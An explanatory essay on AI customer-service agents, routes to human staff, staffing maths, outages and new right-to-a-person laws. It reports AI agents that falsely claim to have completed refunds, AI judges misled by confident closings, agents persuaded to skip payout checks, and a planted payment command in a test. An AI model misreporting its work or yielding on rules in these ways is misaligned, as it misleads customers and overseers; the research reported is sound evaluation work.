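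Agents seem to do worse on procedures taken from real calls. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 500 scenarios drawn from procedures found in about 350,000 call transcripts, and counted an appropriate transfer as a success. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 45 percent of the time on average. Newer models would probably do better.

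Grading is a more lasting problem. GPT-5.4 passed 90.6 percent of the automatic checks. Those checks could confirm that it had used the right tools, but not that a transfer was appropriate. Laskar and colleagues therefore used five AI judges, which gave the same conversations pass rates ranging from 33.8 to 58.6 percent. A provider that grades its own agent this way could make the agent look much better by changing the judge.

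Benchmark scores also depend on a view of who deserves a transfer. In Context2Agent Bench, simulated customers who demanded a person were among the hardest for agents to serve, partly because repeated demands led the agents to make transfers that company policy forbade. *XYEval* (2026) gives the example of a passenger who wanted compensation for flights that had landed successfully. The agent recognized that the policy ruled this out but gave in when the passenger demanded a supervisor. Both benchmarks count such transfers as failures, but they would be correct under a policy that let any customer speak to a person.

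### When the agent doesn't know it has failed

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends that the system start a transfer itself, before a frustrated user has to ask repeatedly, and tell the user why. This is good advice, but it can work only when the system detects the failure.

Agents often report success when they have failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations with models from eight families. In 45 percent of the failed airline conversations and 47 percent of the failed retail ones, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as completing a refund. That comes to about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations.

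A second AI wouldn't have caught most of these. Advani had five models judge whether the agent had succeeded, and measured how often a judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would give 50 percent, and no judge did better than 65 percent. The judges tended to accept a claim of success when the closing message was confident. A much simpler program that learned the typical wording of false claims reached 83 percent.

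False claims made up only 3 percent of failures in the telecom tests, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The tests differed in other ways too, so checking may not explain the whole gap. But a real customer often has information that the agent lacks, just as the router customer can see that the $140 is still on her bill.

The models in Advani's study are about a year old, and newer ones probably make fewer false claims. But even an agent that detected 95 percent of its failures would have no reason to transfer the customers affected by the other 5 percent. Those customers need a way to reach a person without the agent's agreement.

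### Rules for designing an exit

The option to reach a person should be visible from the first turn. If it appears only after several failed attempts, the customers who give up soonest will never see it. Showing it early may also reduce the gatekeeper aversion that discourages people from trying the agent.

Callers should be able to reach a person without talking to the AI agent. A button or a key on the phone works for someone whose speech the agent can't recognise, and who may not be able to say "agent" clearly enough to ask for a person. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice systems, and none passed at least half of its trials on both accuracy and conversation quality. Accents and background noise lowered some scores by up to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The provider should also print a phone number and a postal address on its bills for when the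 whole system is down.

Customers shouldn't have to explain the problem again. Repeating it takes time and is hardest on people who had trouble explaining it the first time. The employee can read the record and begin by checking it: "You returned the router in March and have the receipt. Is that right?"

A company that charges for help from a person should waive the fee when its automated route has failed. Elliott reports that Frontier Airlines charges up to $25 per passenger each way for help from an airport agent, and $35 for booking by talking to its staff. There is a reasonable case for such fees when both routes work, because staff are expensive and passengers who book online would otherwise share the cost. But when the automated route has failed, the fee makes the customer pay for the company's fault.

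Lost time can be a penalty too. If the router customer has 30 days to dispute a charge and spends two weeks in a loop, she has lost almost half of that time. The provider should stop counting the days when she first asks for help.

The identity check mustn't depend on whatever has failed. If someone's email account has been hacked, a code sent to that address can't prove who she is, because the hacker would receive it. The provider could instead ask for a recovery code it issued earlier, call a phone number that has been on file for years, or let her show an identity document at a counter.

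Voicemail, paper forms and letters are worth keeping for times when nobody is available. They can start a case without a language model, and the provider can record the date and send a receipt. Elliott argues that a promised callback isn't good enough, but the New Yorker who had to shout at a pharmacy's phone system wanted only a voicemail inbox. According to Brinsa's blog, Chatbots Behaving Badly, New York City's proposed rule would let businesses offer a message and callback when staff are unavailable or the queue is unreasonably long. A message is a real alternative only if someone with authority answers it by a stated time. One of Elliott's readers spends five to ten minutes on prompts to reach a person and gets voicemail nine times out of ten.

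### Whether too many people would use it

If reaching a person takes one press of a button, many people will press it for things the agent could have done in seconds. Customers with serious problems will then wait longer, behind people asking about opening hours. Even the reader who complained to Elliott about repeated identity checks accepted that many callers want information already on the company's website.

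The objection that people will overuse transfers is strong, but the cost of overuse has to be weighed against the cost of blocking people. At $8 per contact, 100 needless transfers cost a provider $800. Six customers who wrongly pay $140 each because they couldn't reach anyone lose $840 in total. The comparison leaves out the longer wait for everyone else, which depends on how many staff the provider employs.

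A provider can also reduce overuse without hiding the button for reaching a person. It can show the expected wait beside the button, which gives people with simple questions a reason to try the agent. It can also let customers keep talking to the agent while they wait in the queue, and leave the queue if the agent solves the problem, so that trying the agent doesn't delay reaching a person. Some transfers that look like overuse may save work. At Alibaba, chats in which a supervisor stepped in early took much less extra time than those that reached a person after the customer had become upset.

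### Impersonation

The other objection is that a person who can make exceptions can be talked into making one for a thief. In 2023 hackers reportedly broke into the systems of MGM Resorts, the casino company, after phoning its IT help desk and posing as an employee. AI makes this easier because software can now copy a customer's voice. Sam Altman warned about this at the conference where he praised AI customer support, and said he was alarmed that some banks still accepted a voice as proof of identity.

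Closing the phone line wouldn't remove the risk, because people can also talk AI agents into breaking the rules. Devanathan and colleagues hid a crude command to pay out $500 in one customer's message, and no agent obeyed it. But when customers who weren't entitled to a payout politely asked the agent to skip the usual steps, about nine in ten agents paid, even when they had the relevant rule. Most of the few that refused were required to work through a checklist before paying. The researchers didn't test human staff, so their results don't show whether people would have done better.

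The same safeguard can protect a human line. Anyone should be able to reach an employee, but the employee should require stronger evidence for riskier actions. The router case requires little evidence, since a credit on the customer's own bill is almost useless to an impostor. A caller who wants to send money to a new bank account should face a stricter check, and the provider can delay the payment and alert the account holder through the old contact details. For a hacked account like Pollick's, an employee can freeze the account immediately and check the caller's identity before returning any money. If the caller turns out to be an impostor, the employee can lift the freeze.

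Checks also burden honest callers. The Social Security Administration dropped its fraud check on phone claims after the check slowed processing and flagged almost nothing.

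## How many people a working fallback needs

Staff need time to check a caller's identity, read the record and correct a warehouse log, so a well-designed way to reach a person is little use if too few staff are there to answer. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how many a provider needs.

### Why a queue forms

Suppose an AI agent receives 600 contacts an hour and passes 120 of them to staff, who spend an average of ten minutes on each. That makes 1,200 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 20 people continuously busy. Engineers call this a load of 20 erlangs.

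A team of 20 would still fall behind because calls arrive at random. Five may come in one minute and none in the next, and some take half an hour. Staff can't use a quiet minute to answer a call that hasn't come yet, while every rush adds to the queue. The queue tends to keep growing because the team has no spare capacity to clear it.

The Erlang C formula gives the chance that a caller has to wait. If a is the load and c is the number of staff, which must be larger than a, the chance is

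P = B / (F + B), where

F = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

B = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a).

F adds up the situations in which at least one person is free, and B those in which everyone is busy. The exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so 4! is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a call takes s minutes on average, the chance of getting an answer within t minutes is

1 − P × e^(−(c − a) × t / s).

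With 23 staff, P is 0.416, and the chance of an answer within three minutes is 1 − 0.416 × e^(−3 × 3 / 10), or 83 percent. The same calculation for other teams gives:

| Staff | Answered immediately | Within 3 minutes | Within 15 minutes | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 24% | 44% | 83% | 7.6 minutes |
| 23 | 58% | 83% | 99.5% | 1.4 minutes |
| 25 | 79% | 95% | Over 99.9% | 25 seconds |

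A team of 23 would easily meet a 15-minute wait limit but often miss a three-minute one. Recent laws contain both limits. A team of 25 does well on both, but its members are idle for a fifth of the time. Cutting four of the 25 jobs to reduce that idle time would save 16 percent of the wages but make the average wait about 18 times longer.

Small teams need proportionally more spare capacity. With a load of 5, a team needs nine people to answer 95 percent of calls within three minutes. A provider that split its load of 20 equally among four specialist teams, or four languages, would therefore need 36 people to match what 25 can do in a single queue. If the agent improves and passes on fewer cases, the provider will need fewer staff, but each call they answer will cost more.

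The formula assumes that nobody hangs up, so it overestimates the queue. It also assumes that calls arrive at a steady average rate, so it underestimates the queue at busy times such as Monday morning. Dada and colleagues' model of customer service caps the number of people waiting instead of letting the queue grow without limit. This is closer to a phone line that tells callers to try again later, but it makes the queue look shorter because it leaves out the callers who are turned away.

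*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, applies Erlang C to the cases that an agent passes to people. It mainly argues that a provider must set the transfer rule and the number of staff together. If the rule transfers more cases than the staff can handle, the queue never clears. When nobody can review an agent's action in time, *SARC* requires the system to refuse the action. Refusal is a sensible default when an agent tries to delete a database. But for a customer asking for a refund, refusal is the harm she is trying to avoid, so the provider should keep her request open instead.

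### Two hours without the agent

If the agent stops working for two hours, all 600 contacts an hour go to the 23 staff, who can each handle six an hour, or 138 in total. After two hours, they have handled 276 of the 1,200 contacts, and 924 are waiting. If staff answer people in the order they arrived, the last person to join the queue will wait almost seven hours.

The agent then recovers, and staff go back to receiving 120 new contacts an hour. They can handle only 18 more than that, so clearing the backlog of 924 takes about 51 staffed hours (924 / 18). If the line is open ten hours a day, a two-hour failure causes delays for more than five working days.

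This estimate is pessimistic because the agent would normally have handled most of the extra contacts, and many of those are quick. If they take four minutes each instead of ten, the backlog clears in about 19 hours. It will also shrink as some customers give up or go back to the agent. But the spare staff who keep waits short on an ordinary day are far too few for an outage. A team of 25 could have handled only 24 more contacts during the two-hour failure.

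### Outages in 2025 and 2026

A single outage can disrupt both automated and human service. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, runs a call centre system called Amazon Connect. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS's data centres in Virginia disrupted Connect for much of a 13-hour period. Callers heard busy tones or silence, recorded prompts failed to play, the system couldn't route calls to staff, and some staff couldn't sign in, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

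The cause was a timing fault, unrelated to AI, between two programs that updated the address records for a database. One program, running late, overwrote a new set of records with an old one. The other then deleted the old set, which left the address blank until engineers repaired it by hand. Connect and many other services depended on that database, so a company that used Connect for both its automated service and its staff could lose both channels to a single fault.

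AWS customers had trouble getting help, too. The support centre switched to another region as planned, but a separate system there returned wrong account information and locked out legitimate users for almost three hours. AWS had prepared only for that system failing to respond.

Language models also fail, sometimes for longer than the two hours in the example. On 24 August 2026, requests to several Claude models, including those sent by other companies' software, failed more often than usual for two hours and 46 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). On 3 September, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all had problems at overlapping times. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours, and that nobody has confirmed a common cause. *Widespread AI outage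 underway* (Walker, 2026) calls it unusual for all three to fail at once. A provider can reduce the risk by keeping a second model ready, but these overlapping failures are a reason not to rely on that alone.

The fallback a company needs depends on which part of the service fails. On 16 November 2026, a single database query overloaded the American systems of Intercom, which makes the customer service agent Fin, and Fin failed along with the rest of Intercom's platform for 33 minutes, according to APIStatus.watch's *Intercom outage* (2026). Two days later, a fault at an outside model supplier impaired only Fin's phone agent, according to outages.live's *Fin Voice Degraded Performance* (2026). A company could have sent callers to its staff during the second fault, but during the first it would have needed a phone line or form that didn't depend on Intercom.

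These failures are uncommon. APIStatus.watch's *Is Intercom down?* (2026) put Intercom's average uptime at 99.86 percent over the 90 days to early November, or about three hours of downtime. Many incidents affected only one feature, and a typical incident lasted less than half an hour. But in the example, even half an hour without the agent would leave 231 people waiting, and staff would need almost 13 hours to catch up.

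### Preparing for a failure

Callbacks let customers get on with their day, but they don't reduce the work. At ten minutes each, 924 callbacks take 154 hours of staff time. Callbacks do let the provider shrink the queue when the agent recovers. It can message each customer to offer the agent again, while keeping the place of anyone who would rather have the call. If the agent handles its usual four in five, about 185 people remain, and staff can clear that backlog in about ten hours.

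During the AWS outage, software that managed the company's servers fell so far behind that its tasks expired before it could finish them. It put them back in the queue, which made the delay worse, and it made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines. Missed callbacks can cause similar delays on a phone line, because each attempt takes staff time and leaves the customer in the queue. Giving people a fairly precise time for the call should mean fewer missed calls.

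Triage, or sorting requests by urgency, could do more than any other remedy. Only 120 of the 600 contacts an hour would normally need a person, and 23 staff can handle 138. If the provider could pick out the people behind those 120, they would hardly notice the outage, and the rest could wait for the agent. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats triage as a continuing problem of dividing limited staff time among queues while the service is still learning how well its chatbot and staff perform. An outage is a bad time to start learning this, so the provider can decide beforehand which problems come first, such as a stolen account or a deadline that day, and record a simple phone menu that asks about them. Some callers will exaggerate, and others won't recognise their problem in the list, so the menu also needs an option for everyone else.

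Keeping enough reserve staff to replace the agent would be extremely expensive. At ten minutes each, the full 600 contacts an hour would keep 100 people constantly busy, so at least 78 more people would have to be on standby for a failure that might happen a few times a year. A smaller reserve is more realistic. Thirteen extra people could clear the backlog of 924 contacts in about ten hours after the agent recovers. They could be staff from other departments, as at the Social Security Administration, or freelancers, as Klarna tried. Before an outage begins, they need training, accounts and the authority to act.

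A static form is a cheaper fallback. This plain web page asks for the customer's name, contact details, account number and problem, accepts a photograph, and returns a dated receipt. It doesn't use a language model. If 300 people an hour fill it in, staff have 300 fewer calls to answer immediately, and the agent can process the routine requests when it is working again. The provider should run the form on different systems from the agent and the call centre, or the same fault could take it down. The form won't help someone who needs an answer within the hour, and people without internet access still need the phone.

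### When only the hard cases are left

The example assumes that every call to staff takes ten minutes, but the average depends on which cases the agent takes away. Suppose that before the agent arrived, staff handled all 600 contacts an hour, of which 480 took four minutes and 120 took ten, for an average of 5.2 minutes. Once the agent handles the 480 shorter contacts, the staff average rises to ten minutes, and a manager who judges staff by the length of their calls might wrongly conclude that they are working more slowly.

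The same mistake can leave a service with too few staff. A manager who multiplied the remaining 120 contacts by the old average handling time would expect a load of 10.4 and might keep 13 people, when the real load is 20. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had to reverse its job cuts, never published enough to show whether it made this mistake.

Cases can also take longer because they come through an agent. Wang and colleagues found that at Alibaba, chats the agent could not handle took 19 percent longer than similar ones that people handled throughout. If calls in the example took 12 minutes instead of ten, the load would be 24 and a team of 23 would never clear the queue. The provider would need 28 people to answer as many calls within three minutes as before.

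Waiting can make the cases even harder. In 2025, HP made callers wait at least 15 minutes, hoping they would use its website instead. It dropped the policy after staff complained about how angry the callers were, according to *California Lawmaker Proposes 5-Minute Human Customer Support Rule for Big Businesses* (Charlie Mitchell, 2026). Angry callers take longer to help, so the callers behind them wait longer too.

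Nobody knows how much this harms the staff. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) asks whether AI will leave workers with "a residual stream of harder, more draining exceptions", and lists stress, burnout and closer monitoring among the effects researchers should track. It also says the Indian evidence is thin. Some people may prefer the new job, since answering the same question about opening hours 40 times a day is draining too. A provider can track sick leave and resignations to find out how its own staff are affected, and can give them a few minutes between difficult calls. If each call needs two minutes of recovery, it takes up 12 minutes of staff time and the provider needs the same 28 people.

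### Skills that fade without practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in industrial plants. An automatic system handles normal operation, and the operator steps in when something goes wrong. But operators learn how a plant behaves by running it. The better the automatic system is, the less practice they get and the less prepared they are for emergencies, which are now their main job.

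*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to people who supervise AI agents. It reviews studies that link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and loss of skill. In one study, experienced programmers who supervised coding agents became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to check, and found it hard to fix even simple problems. The paper argues for a position, and some of its evidence is preliminary, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

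A clerk who takes calls from an agent, unlike a programmer who watches one, still does the work himself, so a day of difficult disputes should make him better at disputes. But he may lose his knowledge of ordinary cases. A clerk who processes 30 router returns a week knows how long the warehouse usually takes to log one and which courier's receipts are unreliable. If he saw only the disputed returns, he might mistake a common delay for a lost parcel. This risk is plausible, but researchers don't seem to have measured it in call centres.

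New staff may have a bigger problem, because they used to learn on easy calls. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI while learning a task may never acquire the basic skills they need to take over when it fails. In an outage, the staff would have to deal with 480 routine contacts an hour of a kind they had rarely or never handled, so the estimate of four minutes each might be too low.

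The remedy needn't be expensive. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between roles and setting up work so that they keep their skills. If the provider sent one in 20 routine contacts to staff, the staff would get 24 an hour, which at four minutes each would keep 1.6 more people busy on average. The provider would also learn how its staff perform on the same kinds of requests its agent handles. It should choose customers who are happy to speak to a person, and count this work when it plans the team.

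### What a right to a person could cost

A legal right to reach a person could lead more customers to queue for one. In January the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) forecast that AI regulation would increase the volume of staffed customer service by 30 percent by 2028. It expects customers to ask for a person by default, and companies to keep or rehire staff, possibly at higher pay.

In the example, a 30 percent increase means 156 contacts an hour instead of 120. At ten minutes each, the load would rise from 20 to 26, and the provider would need 30 people instead of 23 to answer at least as many calls within three minutes. But the 36 additional contacts would probably involve simpler problems, since the agent now handles those problems. At four minutes each, they would add only 2.4 to the load, so 30 percent more contacts could mean only 12 percent more work.

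The forecast is a judgement by Gartner, a consultancy, which didn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at the number. The forecast could easily be too low for companies that rely heavily on agents. Those 36 people are only 7.5 percent of the 480 the agent serves each hour. If a quarter of the 480 asked for a person instead, the number of staffed contacts would double.

The estimate could also be too high. Charlie Mitchell (2026), in *Gartner Warns New AI Regulations Could Hike Contact Center Demand by 30%*, expects more customers to give AI a chance over time, much as they came to trust online banking, and thinks that companies that obstruct their customers will bear most of the burden. Mitchell has also pointed out that AI can save staff time by suggesting replies and summarising conversations. If such tools cut a ten-minute call to eight minutes, 156 calls an hour would take 20.8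 hours of staff time, hardly more than before the increase.

Cutting staff may save less than providers hope, even without a new law. Gartner (2026) predicted in March that more than half of customer service organisations would double their technology spending by 2028 without an equivalent cut in staff, and that those that cut jobs quickly would risk expensive reversals. It also expects the cost of a request resolved by AI to exceed $3 by 2030, more than many offshore workers cost per request, as suppliers raise prices and agents take on more complicated work. AI prices change too quickly to put much confidence in a forecast that far ahead. If the forecast is right, an AI agent would still cost less than the $8 human contact in the earlier examples, but refusing a transfer would save less.

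### Calls from customers' own agents

People hang up when a phone queue gets long, which limits its length. But a customer's personal AI agent can stay on hold all afternoon with almost no effort from her, call again if the line drops, and dispute charges that she would never have spent an hour on herself. The team of 23 has room for only 18 more ten-minute calls an hour, so a fairly small number of AI callers could make the wait grow without limit.

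So far, this is mostly a prediction. Agents such as the Grok Bot have begun to phone businesses, but nobody seems to have published a count of such calls. Call Centre Helper's *AI and Automation to Reshape Customer Service by 2028* reports that 51 percent of customers in an early 2025 Gartner survey said they would be willing to use an AI assistant to manage their dealings with customer service. That figure doesn't show how many customers have an assistant that makes calls. Gartner's Brad Fager warned that widespread use could cancel out the savings from automation, but he didn't say how many extra contacts he expected.

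Personal agents could also make calls shorter. An agent that gives the clerk the account number, any relevant receipt and a clear request saves several minutes. An agent that only waits on hold and fetches its owner when someone answers adds no more work than if she had called herself. Many agents don't need to reach a person, so a provider can give them a software interface for disputing charges directly. It can also limit each customer to one place in the queue, however many times her agent calls.

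Blocking AI agents that call on people's behalf altogether would be a mistake. For a man with severe dysarthria, an agent that speaks for him may be the only practical way to use the phone, and he needs a clerk who can correct the record as much as anyone else in the queue does.

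## Laws that entitle customers to reach a person

A company has little reason to pay for staff who could take over from its AI agent if the agent's failures mostly hurt customers. California and Spain have responded by giving customers a right to reach a person and setting time limits. The European Union gives a narrower right to people who buy financial services. New York City has proposed a rule under which a business that offers no way to reach a person would have to prove that it wasn't breaking the law.

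| | California, AB 1609 | Spain, Law 10/2025 | EU, Directive 2023/2673 | New York City, proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses with over $500 million in national revenue | Basic services of any size, and other large companies | Companies selling financial services to consumers at a distance | Businesses serving the city's consumers through automated systems |
| What triggers the right | A request | A request | A request, if the company uses online tools | A single step, such as pressing 0 |
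| Time limit | Good-faith effort at 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Three minutes for 95 percent of calls | None | None, but the business must estimate the wait |
| Channel | Those the business already offers | The one used to make the contract, plus a remote one | Not fixed | A queue for a person, or one of seven alternatives |
| Main exemptions | Free services, hospitals, credit bureaus, some phone and water services | Smaller companies outside the basic services | Services with their own EU rules on explanations | The business can rebut the presumption |
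| Enforcement | Public prosecutors, up to $5,000 and then $10,000 | Consumer authorities, or financial regulators | National authorities | City agency, $525 rising to $3,500, plus restitution |
| Status | In force from 1 January 2027 | Companies must adapt by 28 December 2026 | Applied since 19 June 2026 | Open for comment until 18 December 2026 |

### What California's law requires

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), protects customers whose account address is in the state. The law is titled "Customer service chatbots", but it also applies to large companies that have no chatbot, only an old phone menu.

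A company may not present a chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person would probably mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial.

During its regular business hours, the company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service. It must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. The text doesn't let the customer choose between the two. A customer who asks on a Friday afternoon could therefore get an appointment on Monday, which would be acceptable for a disputed router charge but a long wait if a hacker is emptying her account. Pharmacies can instead return the call within one business hour.

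Once a customer has reached someone, the company must try not to keep her on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or more than an hour in total. These limits do not require the company to answer emails, web forms or voicemail messages quickly.

The law requires a good-faith effort, which is less than a guarantee. A company meets the standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed to comply with the law. A company that hires enough people for a normal week hasn't broken the law if an unusually busy day leaves some callers waiting two hours. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies or by computer and telecoms outages, when customers may need staff the most.

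Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so the router customer couldn't sue under it. The penalty depends on what counts as a violation, which the text doesn't define. If each customer counts separately, a company that failed 1,000 people could owe $5,000 for the first and $10,000 for each of the rest, or almost $10 million. If one badly designed phone system counts as a single violation, the company would owe at most $5,000, which is 0.001 percent of $500 million.

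The router customer might not have this right. The law exempts a service if the state utility commission's telecommunications rules cover it and the company complies with them, and her broadband service may meet both conditions.

### How five minutes became fifteen

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill in January 2026, and the Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored it (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act*, 2026). The union's members would gain from a law that keeps people answering phones, which is a reason to check the union's claims about chatbots but not to assume they are wrong.

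The first version was much stricter, with a five-minute limit for reaching a person online or getting past an AI on the phone, according to the legislation-tracking site BillTrack50 (2026). Large businesses would also have had to offer phone service. In March, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, objected to the five-minute limit and to a separate cap on total hold time, though it accepted that customers can find it hard to reach a human (*California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots*, 2026). In April, the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), called the phone requirement "unprecedented".

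By mid-June, the bill no longer included the phone requirement or the attorney general's power to write more detailed regulations. By the end of the month, the limit was 15 minutes or an appointment. The Assembly approved the final version 58 to 18.

The enacted law lacks some customer protections that were in an intermediate version of the bill. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, that version required the company to estimate the wait and let the customer choose between an appointment and the earliest available person. The customer could also choose to communicate by text, email or phone.

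A change made in the bill's final weeks may matter more. In June the bill required companies to give customers a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" way to request a person, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The enacted law requires only a "simple" way, and a company complies if its system responds to commonly understood commands, prompts, menu choices or spoken requests. A company could therefore leave the option off the screen and wait for customers to type "agent", so customers who don't know they can ask would not find it.

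The legislature also moved the cutoff date for the exemption that lets some companies operate without a phone line. In June, the exemption covered companies that had no phone service as of 1 January 2026, a date already past. The cutoff is now 1 January 2027, so a company could close its phone line in December 2026 and still qualify, as long as it offers another way to connect promptly with a person. There is no evidence yet that any company has done this, and the legislature may have moved the date only to match the law's starting date.

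### California's earlier law on food delivery

AB 578, which became law in October 2025 according to LegiScan's *CA AB578* (2025), requires food delivery platforms to provide access to a person when their automated customer service can't deal with a customer's problem.

AB 578 entitles customers to reach a person only if the automated system has failed, whereas under AB 1609 they just have to ask. CalChamber wanted AB 1609, the newer law, to require companies to provide a person only after the chatbot had been unable to help, as AB 578 does. But somebody has to decide that the software has failed, and AI agents often report success when they haven't done what the customer wanted. A customer whose agent wrongly reports that it has refunded her cold dinner might have to show that it hasn't before she could reach anyone. A right that depends only on her request avoids this problem, though it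 leads to some needless transfers, because many people who ask for a person have problems that software could solve in a minute.

### Spain's Law 10/2025

Before *Ley 10/2025*, Spain already required companies that offered customer service by phone or online to provide direct personal attention. The new law's preamble (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2025) describes the problems customers still had. They had to call repeatedly, reached staff who sometimes had no specific training, got conflicting answers and didn't receive the reference numbers that companies were required to give them. The preamble is the government's case for its own law, but it suggests that a right to reach a person does little good without standards for the service that person provides.

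Spain's new law applies to water, gas and electricity suppliers, passenger transport, postal services, telecoms and financial services, whatever the size of the company. Other companies have to comply if they meet any one of three thresholds: at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in annual turnover, or more than €43 million on their balance sheet. The thresholds apply to a whole corporate group, so a company can't avoid the law by splitting into smaller ones. The law also covers foreign companies that sell to consumers in Spain.

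Companies may use AI, but they can't offer only automated service. A customer can ask for a person, and the law defines the "operator" who answers as someone with training suited to the industry. The company must provide service through the channel in which the customer made the contract, and also remotely, for example by post, phone or electronic means. It must reply in the language the customer used. The service must be free, and for some complaints the company gives the customer a receipt and an identifying number.

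Companies have to answer 95 percent of calls within three minutes, which took a team of 25 in the earlier staffing example.

California's limit applies to each request, though a company can miss it in good faith, while Spain's applies to a percentage of calls. Under the Spanish limit, a company that gets 10,000 calls a month can leave 500 people waiting for more than three minutes. The harm is small if those 500 are spread randomly, but they could include every caller to a small team that serves deaf customers or speakers of a minority language. The Spanish law also requires customer service to be accessible and non-discriminatory, which would give those callers a separate ground for complaint.

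Spain's definition of a customer is unusually useful for billing disputes because it includes people whom a company signed up without their consent and people who still get bills for a service they have cancelled. A company therefore can't turn away someone like the router customer on the grounds that its records no longer list her as a subscriber. However, telecoms and financial companies mainly follow their own industries' rules, which the same law amended, and the law's general provisions cover whatever those rules don't. Bank customers, for example, can't file a formal complaint by phone, because the bank needs contract details from them first.

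Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, although the law's preamble, which isn't binding, gives them only six months. The law also requires companies to pay for outside audits of their service, and consumer authorities can fine those that break the rules. As of early December 2026, the deadline is still three weeks away, so there are no results to judge the law by.

### The European Union's narrower right

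Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, gives EU customers the right to reach a person when they buy a financial service at a distance, such as an insurance policy or a savings account sold online. If the company uses online tools such as chatbots, the customer can request and obtain "human intervention" before signing the contract. The person must use the same language as the pre-contract information the company provided.

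After signing, a customer has the right to reach a person only "in justified cases", which the directive doesn't define. A refused insurance claim seems likely to qualify, but a company could argue that an ordinary question about a bill doesn't. The right is part of a set of rules on explaining financial products, so its main purpose is to help people understand what they are about to buy. The directive sets no time limit, and it doesn't require the person who intervenes to have any power to change a decision.

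The directive also works only through national law. A customer in Ireland would have to rely on the Irish legislation implementing it, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. National authorities may interpret "justified cases" differently, at least until the EU's Court of Justice rules on the phrase.

The EU's new consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, also uses the phrase "human intervention". There it applies when lenders use automated processing to judge whether someone can repay a loan, and it leads to a review of the decision rather than general customer service.

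Outside finance, EU consumers have no general right to reach a person. The closest thing to one comes from a 2019 Court of Justice ruling (case C-649/17). German law at the time required online sellers to provide a phone number, and the German federation of consumer organisations had sued Amazon because customers couldn't easily find its number before placing an order. They had to click through a contact page, which offered email, online chat or a callback.

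The court decided that a country couldn't require a phone number in every case. A seller could use other means, such as a contact form, chat or callback, as long as consumers could contact it quickly and communicate with it efficiently. The court was trying to balance consumer protection against what it costs companies, some of them small, to run a phone line.

The EU later changed the underlying directive, and since May 2022 online sellers have had to state a phone number and an email address before the sale. Neither the ruling nor the change requires a human to answer, and no court has settled whether an AI agent's replies count as efficient communication. A company could argue that an agent that replies in one second is quicker and more efficient than a clerk, and for most questions it would be right. But a court could reasonably find that instantly explaining a charge to the router customer,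 who doesn't owe it, isn't efficient communication.

A general right to reach a person could come through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned overhaul of EU consumer law for online services. The European Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text and give companies time to adapt, so customers would probably wait years for any new right.

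### New York City's proposed rule

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service on 20 October 2026. The city calls it the first of its kind in the country, although California had signed AB 1609 three weeks earlier. According to Sundaram, the city's rule would apply to any business operating there, wherever its headquarters are, if technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication in its customer service system. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, the rule would also cover phone menus and require businesses to tell customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a human.

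Brinsa explains that under the proposal, if a business runs an automated system with no route to a person, the city would presume that the business is engaged in a deceptive and unconscionable practice. It would be up to the business to rebut that presumption, whereas normally the city would have to prove that the system misled people. The proposal doesn't directly order businesses to employ someone to answer.

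To avoid the presumption, the business can let customers join a queue for a person in one step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", and tell them roughly how long they will wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, it can offer one of seven alternatives, including a live chat, a contact form, an email address, a message with a promised callback time, or just the hours when staff are available.

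The proposed rule is less demanding than some descriptions of it. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, reports that businesses would have to connect people to a human quickly if a chatbot couldn't help. But if a customer with a router problem asked for a person at a busy hour, the business could offer an email address instead. However, the proposal also prohibits repeatedly and unreasonably directing people to menus or answers that don't address their problem. An unmonitored email address might violate that prohibition too.

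The city has evidence that billing disputes deserve special attention. Brinsa reports that the city cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbots resolved 58 percent of users' returns and cancellations but only 17 percent of their billing disputes. Those chatbots were much weaker than today's agents, but the difference is still informative because the company's own records are often wrong in a billing dispute.

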